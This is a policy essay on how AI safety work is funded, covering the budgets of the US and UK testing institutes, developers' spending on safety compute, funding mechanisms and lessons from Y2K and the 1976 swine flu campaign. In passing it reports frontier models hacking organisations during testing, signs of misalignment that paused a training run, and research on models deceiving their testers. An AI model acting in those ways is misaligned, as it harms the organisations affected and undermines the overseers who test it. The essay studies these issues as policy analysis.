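Congress funds CAISI through annual appropriations. In January 2026 it was still finishing the law that funded the year begun the previous October. When Congress is late, a stopgap law usually keeps agencies at their previous level of spending and bars them from starting new programmes. CAISI could then be unable to hire for an expansion even if nobody opposed it. In June NIST had to prepare its 2028 budget request while still waiting for Congress to settle its 2027 budget. Uncertainty about next year's budget may also deter researchers who have offers from AI companies from joining CAISI.

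Annual funding votes make a programme easy to stop, since Congress only has to leave out the money. It can also do so for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as a dispute over another part of the same bill. A director who needs a favourable vote every year has some reason to avoid publishing findings that would embarrass members of Congress.

Britain sets government budgets several years at a time. The 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and capital budgets, which include research, up to 2029/30. This helps AISI hire, because it can plan a four-year project and offer people jobs on it. The institute had more than 100 technical staff by the time of the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026).

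The settlement is less secure than it looks, because Parliament still approves spending every year and DSIT described its published figures as a guide. DSIT can also move money between years and away from work that isn't delivering the expected results. This is useful when a programme is performing badly, but precautions seldom have results to show. A department that is short of money may therefore cut a precaution to rescue a project whose failure would be more obvious.

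A multi-year settlement also leaves the government free to change who controls the money. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* The same article cites an Institute for Government estimate that a new department costs at least £15 million upfront, and much more in lost productivity. In Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, estimates that such a change takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

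The move puts AISI closer to the prime minister, which may help it get attention in an emergency, but it doesn't make the institute more independent. The Cabinet Office also took over the job of getting the civil service to use more AI, so it now has the same conflict of interest that DSIT had, because it promotes the technology and pays the people who test it.

AISI also depends on others for access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. During the block, a larger budget could have paid for more research but not for access to those models. AISI had resumed testing by October 2026.

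### Reserves and fees

The Treasury keeps a reserve for costs that departments could not foresee and cannot absorb. The reserve provides money quickly, which suits an event such as the rush to fix PHP in October, when nobody could have budgeted the right sum a year earlier. It is poorly suited to precaution, because officials already know that a future model might help someone make a weapon, so they can't call the danger unforeseen. By the time it becomes an emergency, the best moment for spending may have passed. Reserve funding is also one-off, so it can pay for contractors and computing power for a few months, but the work then stops unless a department finds room for it in its normal budget.

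Governments spend money held for unexpected events on whichever event comes first. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes how the government used part of its fiscal buffer, the margin by which it meets its borrowing rules, to absorb higher debt interest caused by the conflict in the Middle East. The extra interest averages £14 billion a year, more than 100 times the new funding for AISI.

Governments could fund a testing body by charging developers fees. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992, and the agency has used them to hire more reviewers and decide faster. If frontier developers paid for each model they submitted, a testing body's income would grow with its workload, and taxpayers would not have to cover the cost of checking a private product.

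But a fee would need a law to enforce it, because AISI tests models under voluntary agreements and a developer that objected to the fee could stop submitting models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), the minister who replied in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

Fees also make a testing body depend on the companies it tests. The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates its fees and review deadlines with the drug industry every five years. It charges many companies, but only a handful of developers make frontier AI models. A body that got a third of its income from one developer would find it awkward to fail that developer's model. A fee-funded programme is also hard to end, because the money keeps coming in without a vote. Parliament could deal with both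 problems by collecting the fees into general revenue and granting the testing body a fixed budget for several years, with a set date for deciding whether to renew it.

### What the bills in Congress would pay for

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, described in the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

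None of the bills had become law, so none had provided any money. Even if one passed, it might not provide much, because Congress normally funds agencies in two steps. One law authorises a programme to spend up to a certain amount, and a separate appropriations law provides the money.

In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). That is about ten times CAISI's present budget. Even if the bill had passed, the appropriations committees could have given CAISI $10 million or nothing. The draft also contained a disputed provision to override state AI laws, which gave opponents of that provision a reason to vote against the funding.

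Underfunding would do more harm to a regulator than to an adviser. If CAISI runs short of staff today, it tests fewer models and developers release the untested ones anyway. If a law required approval before release, an understaffed regulator would have to approve models it hadn't examined properly or make every developer wait. The delay could cost the public far more than Congress had saved on salaries.

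### From extreme risk to security and growth

The British government has changed its official case for spending on AI safety more than once. It set up the 2023 taskforce to help the country build and adopt AI as well as to make AI safe. Extreme risk became prominent that November, when governments meeting at Bletchley Park signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

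In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of them cases of people misusing AI rather than of a model escaping human control. The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

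A ministerial statement issued the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), begins with the government's plan for AI-led prosperity and argues that none of it is possible without mitigating the risks. The £240 million for AISI later came from that plan's funding. By 2026 the growth argument appeared even in answers about risk. When an MP asked whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in part that AISI works to ensure the technology "delivers on its potential for UK growth".

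The US government has gone further. The request to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million puts innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors ahead of testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studying Chinese models.

The British government again cited loss of control as a reason for AI safety work in autumn 2026, after frontier models had hacked several organisations during testing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 12 October Narayan, by then AI minister, promised to change a cyber security bill to deal with "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of near misses. The £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit followed two weeks later. Ministers found this money once they had incidents to cite, but a danger without early warning signs would give them none to cite in advance.

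### Benefits that arrive without a catastrophe

Ministers have a good reason to prefer security and growth as arguments, because a programme with everyday benefits needs less support from a disputed probability. Let B be the benefit that a precaution brings whether or not the catastrophe comes. The break-even probability becomes

p > (C − B) / L

The safety programme in the earlier example costs 10, would prevent a loss of 600 and breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is about 1.7%. If it also brings everyday benefits worth 4, it breaks even at 1%. If those benefits reach 10, it covers its cost even if the catastrophe is impossible, so governments don't need to agree on the probability to justify buying it.

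Some cyber spending produces results that a minister can report every year. Government teams used frontier AI to search public-sector systems and found more than 400 software flaws, which officials then fixed. A monitoring service has also helped to cut the time taken to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Such results also help to win allies. techUK, which represents the industry that AISI tests, had asked the government to give the institute more money.

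The growth argument is much weaker evidence than the flaws. Koopman reports a Treasury claim, based on OECD estimates, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. In an economy of about £3 trillion, a hundredth of a percentage point is worth £300 million a year, so AISI would repay its £120 million if public trust in its tests sped up the adoption of AI very slightly. Almost any programme could pass this test, just as it could pass the test of saving only one American life, which has been applied to CAISI. Nobody has measured whether testing frontier models makes a hospital or a bank adopt AI sooner, and it might make them more cautious.

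DSIT's reporting suggests that AISI fits this kind of case only loosely. The department placed the institute under an outcome called "technology you can trust" and listed one key indicator for that outcome, the percentage of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content online. AISI could succeed or fail at its work without changing that percentage.

The bigger problem may be which projects get funded. Suppose AISI can fund one of two projects, each costing 10. The first finds ordinary software flaws and is certain to save 12, but does nothing about catastrophes. The second has no everyday benefit, but would prevent a loss of 600 that has a 5% chance of happening. Its expected saving is 30, so it is worth 20 more than it costs, while the first is worth only 2 more than it costs. An official who has to defend the budget without mentioning a probability will still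 choose the first, and research on whether a model is deceiving its testers will tend to lose funding to work on fraud.

A finance ministry could limit this by setting aside part of AISI's budget for dangers where work on them brings no everyday benefit. It would then have to publish the probabilities it assumed for those dangers, because nothing else would justify the spending.

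## What companies, customers and donors pay

AI developers can pay for safety work without waiting for a minister or a legislature, and they know their own models better than officials do. They also have reasons to spend less than the danger warrants.

### Why a developer underspends

A developer that prevents a catastrophe pays for the whole precaution but avoids only its own part of the loss. The global catastrophe that Shulman and Thornley describe would kill at least five in nine Americans. At $7 million a life, those deaths alone would amount to a loss of about $1,280 trillion. Anthropic might seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion in its initial public offering, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A catastrophe that destroyed a $2 trillion company would cost its shareholders about 1/640 of that $1,280 trillion.

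Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent such a catastrophe. For the country, it breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is about one in 1.3 million. For shareholders who count only their own money, the chance has to be one in 2,000. (Shareholders and executives could die too, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the accounts.)

Competition adds a second distortion, because delay costs a developer more than it costs society. Suppose a company holds back a model for a month. Its customers lose services worth 10, and the company loses 40 in profit to a rival. The rival gains that 40, so society is only 10 worse off. If the delay reduces danger by an amount worth 25, it benefits society overall, but the company would refuse it even if it valued other people's safety as much as its own profit. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay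 may not reduce the danger by much.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which covers the company's share-sale filing, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but treats its other proposals for slowing AI as steps the whole industry must take together. It also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Competition is probably not the only reason, since Anthropic had also found its old thresholds hard to apply.

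Developers sometimes accept large costs. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026. Its largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward, was still on hold later that week while the company studied signs of misalignment. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI's shares had been publicly traded.

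Some safety work also pays for itself. Businesses won't keep buying a model that leaks their data or doesn't follow their instructions, so developers have good commercial reasons to fix those faults. The underspending is likely to be worst on dangers that mainly affect people who are not customers.

### What the companies report

Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, and it described the returns on that spending as unclear. Outside estimates don't give a figure either. Epoch AI, a research group, divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety.

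Safety work used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12%. Safety work here includes alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation.

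When work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so it considers the figures conservative, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also pointed out that safety research may need less computing power than training a frontier model. Safety's share of staff could therefore be higher than its share of computing power.

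Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the cost was about $350 million in six months, more than four times AISI's planned budget for a full year. The $350 million figure assumes that one week in July was typical and that all internal use was research, and it leaves out salaries.

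OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the working weeks the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who moved from other work, and growth sped up after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI also reports that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% extra computing. Heath explains that this is 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) that the company monitors, not of all its internal inference. If the company monitored a quarter of its internal inference, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

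| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% | Safety's share of computing power for AI research, one week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 12% | The same, for research by AI agents only |
| Anthropic | 5.2% | Employees in security and related roles, 2025 |
| OpenAI | About 20% extra | Computing added to the inference that it monitors, August 2026 |
| OpenAI | 77% increase | Recorded working weeks on safety and alignment, January to September 2026 |

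These numbers are not enough to rank the two companies. The 77% rise could have started from a high or low level, and the other figures are shares of different things.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a common measure, the share of each company's publications that are about safety. Its researchers had an AI model judge each publication's topic from its title. They advise readers to give less weight to the gap between Google DeepMind and the other two companies, because a paper in an index is not equivalent to a blog post on a company's front page. A company could also raise its share by publishing more of the safety work it already does.

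None of these measures includes the cost of delays. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A delay like that could cost more than a year of safety salaries without adding to the 6%.

Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor measures like these.

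### Pledges and targets

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, over the next four years. It set up a Superalignment team to do the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20%.

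The pledge would have become less important even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered only the computing power secured by 2023. If a company's total triples in a year, 20% of the old total is less than 7% of the new one. If the total triples again, it is about 2%. That rate is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

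In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Because the target is a share, safety spending would rise as budgets grow. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that target, though the comparison is rough because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than the company counted as safety.

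Anthropic sets out dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap but doesn't promise a share of its resources. In May 2026 it moved the deadline for the first phase of some experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, so that it could use the same resources for a broader security upgrade that it expected to do more for safety. That may have been the right decision, and outsiders could see the delay because the company had published the original date. But a company that chooses easy goals can meet every deadline and still do too little.

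### Taking computing power from customers or from research

More safety research requires computing power that is now used for other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks which work a developer should take it from. In his model, the developer initially uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, which makes AI models more powerful, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

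The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. During this period, people may permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk grows with each month that an AI system of a given ability is in use. The rest comes with each gain in ability, no matter how slowly developers make it. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both kinds of risk from then on.

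A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. In the main version, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. No level of ability may arrive more than 12 months late.

New abilities still arrive on schedule if the computing power for safety research comes from customers. If it comes from capability research instead, progress slows and safety researchers have longer to learn before each dangerous step. Slower progress also means more months of exposure at each level, but on Gan's numbers the extra learning matters more. A unit of safety research reduces the danger by 25% more when its computing power comes from capability research than when it comes from customers.

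However, slowing research also delays the end of the period, when the developer no longer needs capability research and the computing power used for it becomes free. If customers can use all of that computing power, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so they lose a lot with every month of delay. If they can use none of it, perhaps because the developer built the equipment for training and it is poorly suited to serving customers, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less by waiting.

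| Customers' share after development ends | Cost to customers per unit taken from research | Danger removed per unit of cost, if research pays | Danger removed per unit of cost, if customers pay | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66 | 0.062 | 0.084 | Customers |
| 45% | 37 | 0.111 | 0.084 | Capability research |

Taking a unit of computing power directly from customers lowers their index of services by 39 in both cases. Customers and capability research are equally good sources if customers end up with 63.5% of the computing power. Above that share, taking computing power from customers reduces services less than taking it from capability research. Below it, some should come from capability research as well.

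When customers pay at a constant rate, the developer can raise safety's share from 5% to about 15% within the limit, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The best customer-funded schedule that Gan tested lowers it to 51% by putting more than a third of computing power into safety at first and returning to 5% halfway through the climb in ability. Early safety work helps more because the knowledge gained reduces all the later danger, and customers lose less while there is less computing power to share and the models are weaker.

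The fall from 75% to 51% is a scenario, not an estimate of what safety research can do. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%, an assumption adapted from another of that group's judgements. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, so the results can't be evidence that it does. With a starting probability of 25%, the same method gives 14%. In both cases the schedule removes about half of the accumulated danger.

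Less favourable assumptions change the result drastically. In one version, the danger continues after development ends, and a constant customer-funded programme lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%. In another, safety research is weak, applies poorly to stronger models and also speeds up capability research, and the probability falls from 98.64% to 98.06%. All versions have a single developer, whose rivals are represented by the 12-month limit, and a regulator who can see and enforce the split.

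Gan also applies the model to Anthropic. If capability research uses more than 64% of computing power, taking computing power from that research costs less than taking it from customers, however much customer use can be postponed. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, so he concludes that the computing power should come from capability research. He accepts that research's true share could be lower, because the 73% includes free users and internal use.

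The share could easily be low enough to change the answer. Excluding free users, whose cost Tom's Hardware puts at no more than $640 million, it is at least 66%. If 6% of the remainder is safety work, excluding that too could lower the share to 62%, just below the threshold. The company doesn't publish figures precise enough to settle the question.

The finding about large programmes matters more for policy. In the main version, once customers have to give up about 30% of their services, slowing research causes a smaller loss than cutting services further, even if customers could later use all the freed computing power. Each further cut hurts customers more because they have less left. A small increase in safety work might require cuts only to customers' services, but a very large one would probably slow progress too.

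### Four ways to raise the money

Governments could make developers pay for these programmes or leave the funding to donors. These options differ in who controls the money and how people could get round the rules.

| Method | Who pays | Who decides | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI chips | Chip buyers, who pass some of the cost on to customers | The legislature sets the rate and spends the money | Rent chips abroad, or use chips that the law doesn't cover |
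| Mandatory spending share | Developers, at the expense of customers, research or profit | The regulator sets the share; the developer picks the projects | Relabel capability research as safety |
| Liability with insurance | Developers, through premiums and damages | Courts and insurers | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Announce sums without dates, or count loosely related grants as safety |

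Jones, whose estimates of justified spending run to large shares of GDP, ends his paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. A law that named only GPUs would push developers towards other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which Anthropic uses alongside GPUs. A 1% charge on OpenAI's $50 billion of computing would raise $500 million, about six times AISI's annual budget.

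The main advantage of a tax is that the companies that pay it don't choose the research. The main drawback is that a hospital that buys chips to read scans, or a team that needs them for safety research, would pay the same rate as a frontier developer. The legislature could also spend the revenue on something else.

Requiring AI developers to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety would keep the money with the people who have the models and the expertise. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some work is both. Anthropic classifies work that serves both aims equally as capability research. A legal minimum for safety would give developers an incentive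 to classify such work as safety research instead.

A regulator could accept only published research, or projects that an independent panel had approved. That would make relabelling harder, but some safety work has to stay secret, such as research on how to get past a model's filters. Requiring a fixed share of computing power would also reward a developer for running experiments that use a lot of it when smaller ones would teach the developer as much.

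The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests incentives that apply only when automated AI research passes a risk threshold. Developers would then have a reason to move resources away from the most dangerous research and towards serving customers, making such research safer or helping society cope with AI. This avoids burdening developers whose work poses little risk. But it could give a developer a reason to deny that it had crossed the threshold, the same weakness Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy.

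Liability can lead developers to pay for safeguards without officials setting a safety budget, provided that insurers can judge the risk and check the safeguards. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, for which its developer is liable. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would charge $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the premium by $50 million a year, so the developer would buy it if it cost $30 million a year.

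For a catastrophe, the insurer can do neither very well, and no company could pay $1,280 trillion in damages. Insurers would probably exclude or cap such losses. American law similarly caps what nuclear reactor operators owe for a serious accident. They must carry insurance and share the cost up to that cap, and the public bears the rest. Liability is therefore best suited to harms that are large but payable, such as a cyber attack by an AI agent. It might still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the same safeguards prevent both, as Tan argues.

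Philanthropy can move faster than any of these because it needs no new law, and donors can support work too speculative for a finance ministry. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It had earlier committed $25 billion to similar causes without saying when it would spend the money. OpenAI's non-profit gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

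Some of that $1 billion is for causes that testing bodies would not count as AI safety, such as health research and AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health. The foundation's wealth is also tied to OpenAI, in which it held a stake valued at $130 billion in October 2025. If research it funded slowed OpenAI's releases and reduced the company's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion, more than the year's grants. Its board might well fund such research anyway, but a donor without shares in the company would find the decision easier.

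### When developers fund public programmes

Developers also give money and computing power to governments that test their models. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 the institute announced the fund's first 60 projects and a total of £27 million from several partners. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

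Accepting contributions from OpenAI gives AISI a conflict of interest, because AISI judges whether OpenAI's models are safe and a harsh judgement could put the next contribution at risk. Even if no one tells them to, researchers may also avoid topics that would embarrass a company whose money, models or jobs they hope to get later.

Several arrangements limit the problem. AISI selects projects through its existing process, which OpenAI says its money does not influence. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's grant. Individual grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, so the fund doesn't depend on a few large projects. AISI's staff are civil servants, whose code forbids them to accept gifts that might compromise their judgement. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget, so AISI could lose it without having to close.

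These safeguards protect the choice of projects better than they protect AISI's wider relationship with OpenAI. Grant winners may never deal with the company, but AISI's leaders have to whenever they want early access to one of its models.

Britain's National AI Biosecurity Initiative depends more heavily on developers. Model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic could be worth up to £200 million, which would exceed the £165 million of public money that techUK lists for the whole initiative.

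According to its accounts, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If the same ratio applied to OpenAI and both companies had spare capacity, providing £200 million of credits would cost them roughly £30 million. But Anthropic says demand exceeds its capacity, and if the credits displace paying customers, the cost is closer to the full £200 million.

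The greater risk is that the lab comes to depend on its suppliers. Credits pay only for the donors' own models, so the lab's scientists have a reason to build their tools around Claude and ChatGPT even if a rival's model is better for the job. When the credits run out, the lab would need up to £200 million to buy the same usage, twice its public funding of £100 million. It would have to negotiate with companies that know switching would be hard.

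Refusing the companies' help would also have drawbacks, because the lab is meant to help develop medical countermeasures to new pathogens and the companies control some of the best models for that work. The government has relied on them before. LBC reported that the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the PHP flaws, to contain the disruption.

Ministers could keep accepting the help while making the lab less dependent on it. They could fix the amount and duration of the credits in advance, so that a company could not withdraw them after a critical finding. They could also reserve some public money for models from other suppliers. The lab should have the right to publish evidence that a donor's model could help someone make a weapon, with a delay if the details are dangerous.

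It would also help if British officials who negotiate with developers accepted a cooling-off period before going to work for one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its rules for the outside organisations that examine its models.

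## Three costly precautions and their official reviews

No AI safety programme has run long enough for anyone to judge whether it was worth the money. Official reviewers have tried to judge this for three older precautions: the repair of computers before the year 2000, the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, and Britain's response to the influenza pandemic of 2009. In all three cases the harm was far smaller than governments had feared. Reviewers approved of the computer repairs, criticised the 1976 campaign and disagreed about the 2009 response.

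### The year 2000 computer repairs

Memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49, but in 2000 it would get 00 − 50 = −50. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) describes how data standards of 1968 and 1971 made this shortcut normal practice. Robert Bemer, an early critic of those standards, warned in 1971 that two-digit years called for "extreme caution", and in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, programmers mostly expected new systems to replace the old ones before then.

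By the late 1990s, experts knew the cause and the date but not what would happen to any particular system. A program given an impossible date might keep running, fill a database with errors or stop, and Loeb writes that it was almost impossible to predict which. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said in June 1998 that he could not tell whether the result would be "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

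Forecasts for embedded chips, the processors inside machinery, show how wide the uncertainty was. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. Analysis of tests in the last three months of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001%. For a million chips, the forecast fell from 20,000–30,000 failures to 10. By then, organisations had been paying for repairs for about four years.

The cost estimates are rough. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) cites a Commerce Department figure of about $100 billion for American government and business, including about $8.5 billion spent by the federal government. Private estimates went as high as $225 billion for the United States and ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion for the whole world. Some of this was not extra spending, because organisations used existing computer budgets or replaced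 equipment a few years early.

Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000. Some Medicare payments arrived late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage, but the committee found no serious disruption anywhere.

Martyn Thomas, who led consulting teams on the Y2K problem and later became a professor of software engineering, thinks the repairs are the reason so little went wrong. The blog post *Y2K* quotes his account at length. His best evidence comes from tests in which engineers set a system's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. A Swedish utility tried it on a nuclear reactor's computers, which shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

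These tests are unusually good evidence because they show what a particular system would have done if its owner hadn't fixed it. They don't show how serious the failure would have been. Chrysler might have needed an hour or a month to reopen its plant. One locked factory is also a much smaller problem than thousands locking on the same morning and needing the same programmers.

### The countries that spent little

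Sceptics argue that if the spending had prevented failures, countries that started late and spent little should have had more of them, yet those countries also had few. Most analysts thought that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and the Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

That argument fails because the countries were not alike and repairs in one country helped others. The United States had more systems, and they were more interconnected, so more could go wrong. Multinational companies repaired their sites abroad and pressed their host countries to prepare. Suppliers that had corrected a product for one customer could give the same correction to their other customers.

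Late starters also paid less for the same work. Thomas reports that repairing the software on large business computers cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Automated tools later cut the price to a few cents, although experts had expected it to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Repairing a program of 500,000 lines would have cost at least $500,000 in 1996 and about $25,000 later, at five cents a line.

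The failures are also harder to count than the comparison suggests. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

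The comparison therefore measures what a country gained from its own early spending when others were spending heavily. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, just as the good health of an unvaccinated child in a vaccinated school can't show what measles would do without vaccines.

It does show that not every country needed a programme as large and as early as America's. Many late starters got through the first weeks by turning their clocks back, switching to manual operation or keeping extra staff on hand. An American company with an unimportant system might also have done better to wait, but it would have been betting that prices would fall when they were forecast to rise. And if every company had waited, nobody would have paid to develop the tools. Some of the money was wasted. Thomas concedes that suppliers forced unnecessary upgrades on customers, in some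 cases by refusing to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock.

The Senate committee judged that the effort was justified by what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999. That is the right way to judge the decision, but the committee did not estimate the losses the repairs had prevented or ask whether spending $60 billion would have worked as well as spending $100 billion. The committee also had a stake in the verdict, because it had held 35 hearings and written hundreds of letters urging organisations to act, and its final report includes an account of its own contributions.

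The programme brought benefits that did not depend on the size of the danger. Many organisations found that they had no accurate list of their own computers, and some documented old systems for the first time. Congress passed a law limiting the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith, making it easier for them to learn from each other. The committee hoped that these information-sharing networks would go on to protect infrastructure from hackers. But the committee closed on 29 February 2000, and the United Nations-backed centre that had coordinated work between countries was due to close the next day.

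The evidence on trust is only impressionistic. Loeb writes that people tend to look back on the problem with a shrug or a laugh, but that doesn't show whether they became less willing to believe the next warning about computers.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base, fell ill with influenza, and one left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. The cause was a swine flu virus, which experts linked to the pandemic of 1918–19. Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the episode for the government, described these events to WNYC Studios. The 1918 pandemic had killed at least 20 million people, so the prospect of another was terrifying.

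In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), asked his superiors to approve enough vaccine for the whole population, and gave them about two weeks to decide. He described a pandemic as a strong possibility but would not estimate its probability. President Gerald Ford accepted the plan and asked Congress for $135 million. Insurers then refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and Congress had to pass a law to handle injury claims.

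*The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, recounts that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine but the disease never reappeared. Doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, describes the syndrome in his introduction to the book as often paralysing and sometimes fatal. The CDC estimates that there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. Officials suspended the campaign in December.

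The side effects alone don't make the decision a bad one. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, or about 20 deaths among 40 million people. If a pandemic would kill one person in 200 and the vaccine would prevent all those deaths, the vaccine would on average prevent as many deaths as it caused even if the chance of a pandemic was only one in 10,000.

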